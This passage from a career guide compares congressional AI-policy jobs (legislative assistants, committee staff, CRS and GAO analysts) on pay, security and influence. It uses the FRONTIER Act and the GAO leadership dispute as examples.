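Getting hired at GAO is difficult. In fiscal 2025 it hired fewer than 10 entry-level employees, and its staff shrank by about 100. Even if Congress grants GAO's full budget request for fiscal 2027, the agency's staff will still be about a tenth smaller than at the end of fiscal 2024.

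People with AI skills have better prospects. In October 2026 GAO planned to speed up the hiring of AI specialists, and under its AI strategy they would work throughout the agency, so it makes sense for applicants to look beyond STAA. The Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, for example, worked on both the Homeland Security audit and the new assessment, and it hired 121 cybersecurity specialists between 2019 and early 2025.

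STAA has also hired through student internships and a one- to three-year fellowship for postdoctoral researchers, which took its first group in fiscal 2024. With so few ordinary entry-level openings, these routes are worth trying if GAO still offers them.

GAO's inspector general reported an average hiring time of 103 days for contracting, personnel and IT posts. That figure is a poor guide to how long an analyst would wait, because it doesn't cover analyst jobs.

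### Threats to GAO's independence

GAO depends on Congress for its budget, and some members want the agency to be much smaller. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's funding for fiscal 2026 by nearly half. Congress kept the funding about level instead, but the House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would again cut it deeply.

GAO had been accusing the administration of illegally withholding money. A deep cut to GAO's budget during that dispute could lead its staff to avoid angering the majority party, whatever the reason for the cut. Supporters of a smaller GAO can argue that Congress should cut its own spending before asking agencies to cut theirs.

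The choice of Eric Ueland to lead GAO raises a more direct conflict of interest. Ueland has worked for one side of the dispute over withheld money as deputy director of the White House budget office, and as Comptroller General he would run the agency that judges that dispute.

Critics object to both the nominee and the process. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who chairs the committee handling the nomination, gave members of the selection panel 24 hours to submit candidates, according to *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process* (Heckman, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, warned in *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head* that confirming Ueland would endanger GAO's independence for 15 years.

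Ueland has promised to oversee the administration and said "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). Ueland also said there had been little discussion of the job with the budget director, Russell Vought. Ueland was a senior Republican Senate aide for years, and someone with that background might well defend Congress's powers. These points in Ueland's favor are reasonable, but they don't resolve the complaint about the process, and senators can't test the promise before they vote.

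A new Comptroller General's effect on an AI analyst would probably depend on the kind of work the analyst does. Most of GAO's work comes from mandates and requests, and a new Comptroller General couldn't drop a study that the law requires. Technology assessments would be easier to cut because GAO starts many of them itself. A leader with little interest in AI could approve fewer of them without changing what analysts write.

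Heckman reported that, as of December 1, the Senate was preparing to vote by the end of the year. Senators would have to vote on Ueland separately because Senator Thom Tillis had objected to a group vote.

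## Working on AI for a member or a committee, and how the jobs compare

The partisan jobs closest to an analyst's are *legislative assistant* in a member's personal office and *professional staff member* on a committee. Both can involve a lot of AI policy. When members of Congress lose an election, everyone in their offices needs a new job, while analysts at CRS and GAO keep theirs and advise the new members.

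### The legislative assistant

A legislative assistant handles several subjects for one member, so the same person might cover AI, telecommunications, small business and veterans' affairs. The job varies a lot between offices because the House is several hundred separate employers with about 10,000 staff in total, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Positions with Members and Committees*. Each member decides what the job involves, so the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) relies on job advertisements to describe typical duties.

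A legislative fellow job listed on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, is a good example of the work. The fellow leads on a set of issues, writes bills and amendments, recommends votes, prepares the member for hearings, drafts speeches and negotiates with other offices. To write a bill, the fellow usually explains the member's aim to the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers produce the legal text, and then checks that the text does what the member wanted.

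The clearest difference between an assistant's job and an analyst's is that the assistant recommends how the member should vote. Suppose the House will vote this afternoon on exempting open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, from a safety audit. The assistant has a few hours to find out what the exemption would do, who wants it, and how it fits with the member's earlier votes and the interests of employers in the district. The assistant might then write half a page that ends by recommending a yes or no vote. A CRS analyst could help with everything except the recommendation.

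### The committee professional staff member

Professional staff cover a narrower field and usually know it better. House Science oversees federal research and the agency that writes technical standards for AI, while Senate Commerce covers much of the technology industry and consumer protection. A staffer on either committee could spend most of the year on AI.

To plan a hearing, the staffer works out what the chair wants to learn or prove, finds witnesses, writes a background memo and drafts questions, including follow-ups in case a witness avoids a question. Kevin Kosar, the former CRS manager, told Statecraft that CRS will write a confidential memo with background and suggested questions. He said some committees work closely with CRS from the first study of a topic to the finished bill. Chairs who mainly want to make partisan points hardly use CRS.

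The other half of the job is negotiation. Before a committee votes on a bill, its majority and minority staffs try to settle disagreements over the text, so that members only have to argue about the rest. If the bill passes, a staffer who got one definition changed at this stage may affect more companies than any report could.

### Pay, turnover and hiring

Committee staff earn much more than legislative assistants. The median House legislative assistant earned $80,110 in 2025, in 2026 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found a median of $129,509 for professional staff on House committees, and the middle half earned between about $107,000 and $152,000.

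Senators pay their assistants more than representatives do. The median for Senate assistants was $93,124 in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senate committees paid professional staff a median of $111,404 in fiscal 2024, in 2025 dollars. The agency reported that this was 18% less than the year before, but such a large drop may partly reflect which people were in the data.

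CRS offered a new AI analyst at least $99,200 in 2024, more than the $89,583 that the best-paid of the 45 House assistants in the 2025 sample received. The gap has been narrowing. After inflation, assistants' median pay rose 11% between 2021 and 2025, while the federal pay scale in Washington fell 2%. Assistants can also move up quickly, and the median House legislative director earned $122,657.

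These figures leave out some of the people a job seeker would most want to know about. CRS counted only staff who held the same title for the whole year, which excludes anyone who quit midyear. It also has no first-year data for the offices of new members, who are now hiring for every position.

House employment is *at will*, so an office can dismiss someone at any time without showing cause. Committee staff face an extra risk. The majority party usually gets about two-thirds of a House committee's staff budget, so a party that loses the chamber has to let committee staff go even if its committee chair wins reelection.

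Current data on turnover are poor. The Congressional Research Service found that between 2006 and 2016, the median time staff in House members' offices had held their positions rose for three job titles and did not change for 13. For House committee staff, it found that the median rose for nine titles and did not change for four. These figures are a decade old and don't cover AI staff separately.

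The November 2026 elections have opened many positions. *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that lawmakers and outside experts want former agency employees to apply because they know how programs work from the inside. The U.S. House of Representatives' *New Member Resume Bank* takes applications for newly elected members' offices through separate Democratic and Republican pages. Applicants pay for their own interview travel, and the House doesn't cover moving costs.

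The job market is harder than "thousands of jobs" suggests, because experienced staff from departing members' offices will want many of them. NOTUS, a news site, interviewed a laid-off aide to Kamala Harris who had applied for 70 jobs, 25 of them on Capitol Hill, and had gone through writing tests and final interviews without getting an offer. One person's experience can't show the odds, but First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* found that House staffing began to fall again in 2025 and permanent entry-level jobs have gradually declined while offices hire more interns.

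### Fellowships

Technical people often start working in Congress through a fellowship. An outside organization selects and usually pays the fellow, who interviews with several offices and then works in one for about a year. The office gets an expert without using its own salary budget and may hire the person afterwards.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent fellows to Congress since 1973. It generally requires a doctorate, although engineers can qualify with a master's degree and work experience. TechCongress, which placed its first fellows in 2016, recruits engineers, computer scientists and other technologists. The Horizon fellowship began in 2022 and focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It places fellows in federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress.

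A fellow does much the same work as a legislative assistant or a committee staffer, but a one-year fellowship is short compared with the time a bill takes to move through Congress. AAAS fellows usually start in September. One who arrived in 2025 to work on AI might have spent nine months learning how the House works before seeing the first draft of a major bill, and left soon after it was introduced.

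In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding Horizon fellows in offices working on AI rules. Members choose their fellows and can ignore their advice, so funding a fellow doesn't guarantee a member's vote. But an office with nobody else who understands AI may not notice which risks its fellow tends to bring up.

### One bill at four desks

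In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers expected the draft to fail.

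Seven weeks later the two members and four colleagues introduced a more targeted bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require the largest AI developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, undergo independent audits and report safety incidents. It would also replace differing state rules with a single national standard. In Representative Jay Obernolte's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill. The release quotes six members and names no staff, so the account of each job below is illustrative.

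Obernolte's legislative assistant would have read the comments on the June draft, suggested what to drop and worked out new wording with Trahan's office. The assistant might also have drafted Obernolte's quotation for the press release. The work would have appeared under the members' names. In another office, an assistant whose boss was considering cosponsoring might have had a day to write a one-page memo with a recommendation.

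If a committee took up the bill, its professional staff would need several weeks to prepare a hearing. Representative Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, says the bill covers companies according to how much they invest in AI research and development. Staff might invite a large developer, a startup and an auditor to testify about where to set the investment threshold. The majority and minority staffs would then negotiate changes. The chair would probably offer the resulting amendment, so the public would see the chair's name on it and might never learn who worked out the compromise.

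An aide could also ask CRS which companies the threshold would cover. Within a day or two, an analyst might reply confidentially that a company could build a powerful model cheaply and fall below the threshold. If several offices asked, the analyst might spend a few weeks writing a two-page public paper under their own name. It would describe different ways to define a large developer but make no recommendation.

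GAO could give quick technical comments on the bill's text, but its main work would come after the bill became law. Congress might include a mandate, probably written by a committee staffer, for GAO to report within two years on whether the audits catch serious problems. If the bill passed early in 2027, the report would be due in 2029. GAO would publish it under its own name, credit the team inside, and perhaps recommend changes to the agency that runs the program.

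If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, someone will have to introduce it again. The CRS analyst could update the paper for the new version, but Obernolte's assistant could keep working on the bill only if Obernolte still wanted to spend time on it.

### The four jobs side by side

| | Legislative assistant | Committee professional staff | CRS analyst | GAO analyst |
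|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirements | The member decides; earlier work in Congress helps | The chair or ranking member decides; subject experience helps | Policy knowledge, analysis and writing; structured interview | Policy or technical skills; very few entry-level openings |
| Pay | Median about $80,000 in the House, $93,000 in the Senate | Median about $130,000 in the House, $111,000 in the Senate | $99,200 to $128,956 for the 2024 AI opening | Pay bands, each covering a wide range |
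| Security | Low; depends on the member's seat | Low; depends on the employer and the majority | High after a one-year probation | Fairly high, but exposed to budget cuts |
| Depth of subject | Several subjects at once | One committee's field | One subject, often for years | One study at a time, alongside specialists |
| Speed | Hours to weeks | Days to months | Hours for advice, longer for reports | Sometimes a day for advice, often a year for reports |
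| Freedom to advocate | Argues in private; follows the member in public | Argues in private; follows the chair or ranking member in public | Can state findings, but not how to vote | Recommends in audits; lists options in assessments |
| Public authorship | Very little | Very little | Name on public reports, not on private advice | Credit inside GAO's reports |
| Later careers | Senior staff jobs, lobbying, elected office | Staff director, agencies, industry | Often stays; sometimes think tanks | Promotion within GAO, other oversight jobs |

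The last row is based mostly on individual cases. *These incoming members of Congress have been here before* (Heller 2026) describes newly elected members who had once been congressional staff, but many more aides never run for office. Lobbying is a more common route. House staff who earn at least three-quarters of a member's salary ($130,500) can't lobby their former office or committee for a year after leaving. The median committee staffer earns just under that threshold.

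### Who has more influence?

The advantage of a partisan job is the chance to change the law. Whoever sets the threshold in the FRONTIER Act may decide which companies have to hire auditors, and no CRS report can do that. An assistant can also tell the member that a bill should fail. But most bills never become law, and the assistant's influence depends on a member who may lose the seat, move to another committee or lose interest in AI.

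A CRS analyst can advise both a bill's sponsors and its opponents, and will probably still be there for the next version, but can't say whether the bill should pass. Kosar also told Statecraft that members sometimes denounce CRS for publishing inconvenient facts and that the analysts can't fight back. GAO can press harder for change, but it mostly presses agencies rather than Congress.

Much of the disagreement is about what Congress lacks. If members want workable AI rules but don't understand the technology, an analyst who can explain it to both parties may do more good than one more aide. Kosar thinks many members are "show horses" with little interest in research. If he's right, even an excellent memo may go unread, and someone the member already trusts has a better chance of being heard. The FRONTIER Act gives a little support to the view that members want workable rules, because its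 sponsors asked for expert criticism and then changed their bill. But Peters was praising his own side in a press release, and the experts he credited came from outside Congress.

Hardly anyone has measured this. First Branch Forecast reports that congressional staff are discouraged from answering surveys and that few studies have placed researchers in offices to watch staff work. The existing studies are mostly old or limited to areas such as science. First Branch Forecast suggests copying a 2017 British study that surveyed 157 people about how Parliament uses research, though the British results can't show what American staff do.

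In an American survey, also from 2017, by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional offices, most senior staff called access to nonpartisan expertise very important, but only about a quarter were very satisfied with it. That suggests Congress wanted more or better help than it was getting, but it doesn't show that the help changed any votes. Staff sometimes look for research to support a view they already hold, so they could use CRS reports heavily and still be influenced very little by them.

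Career guides are more confident. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and Horizon, which runs the fellowship, both present Congress as a place where fairly junior people can affect policy. That seems true of some offices. But the guides rely largely on the judgment of people who know the field and the experience of those who did well in it, and Horizon also has an interest in attracting applicants. An aide who spent two years on a bill that died in committee might be less confident that junior staff can affect policy.
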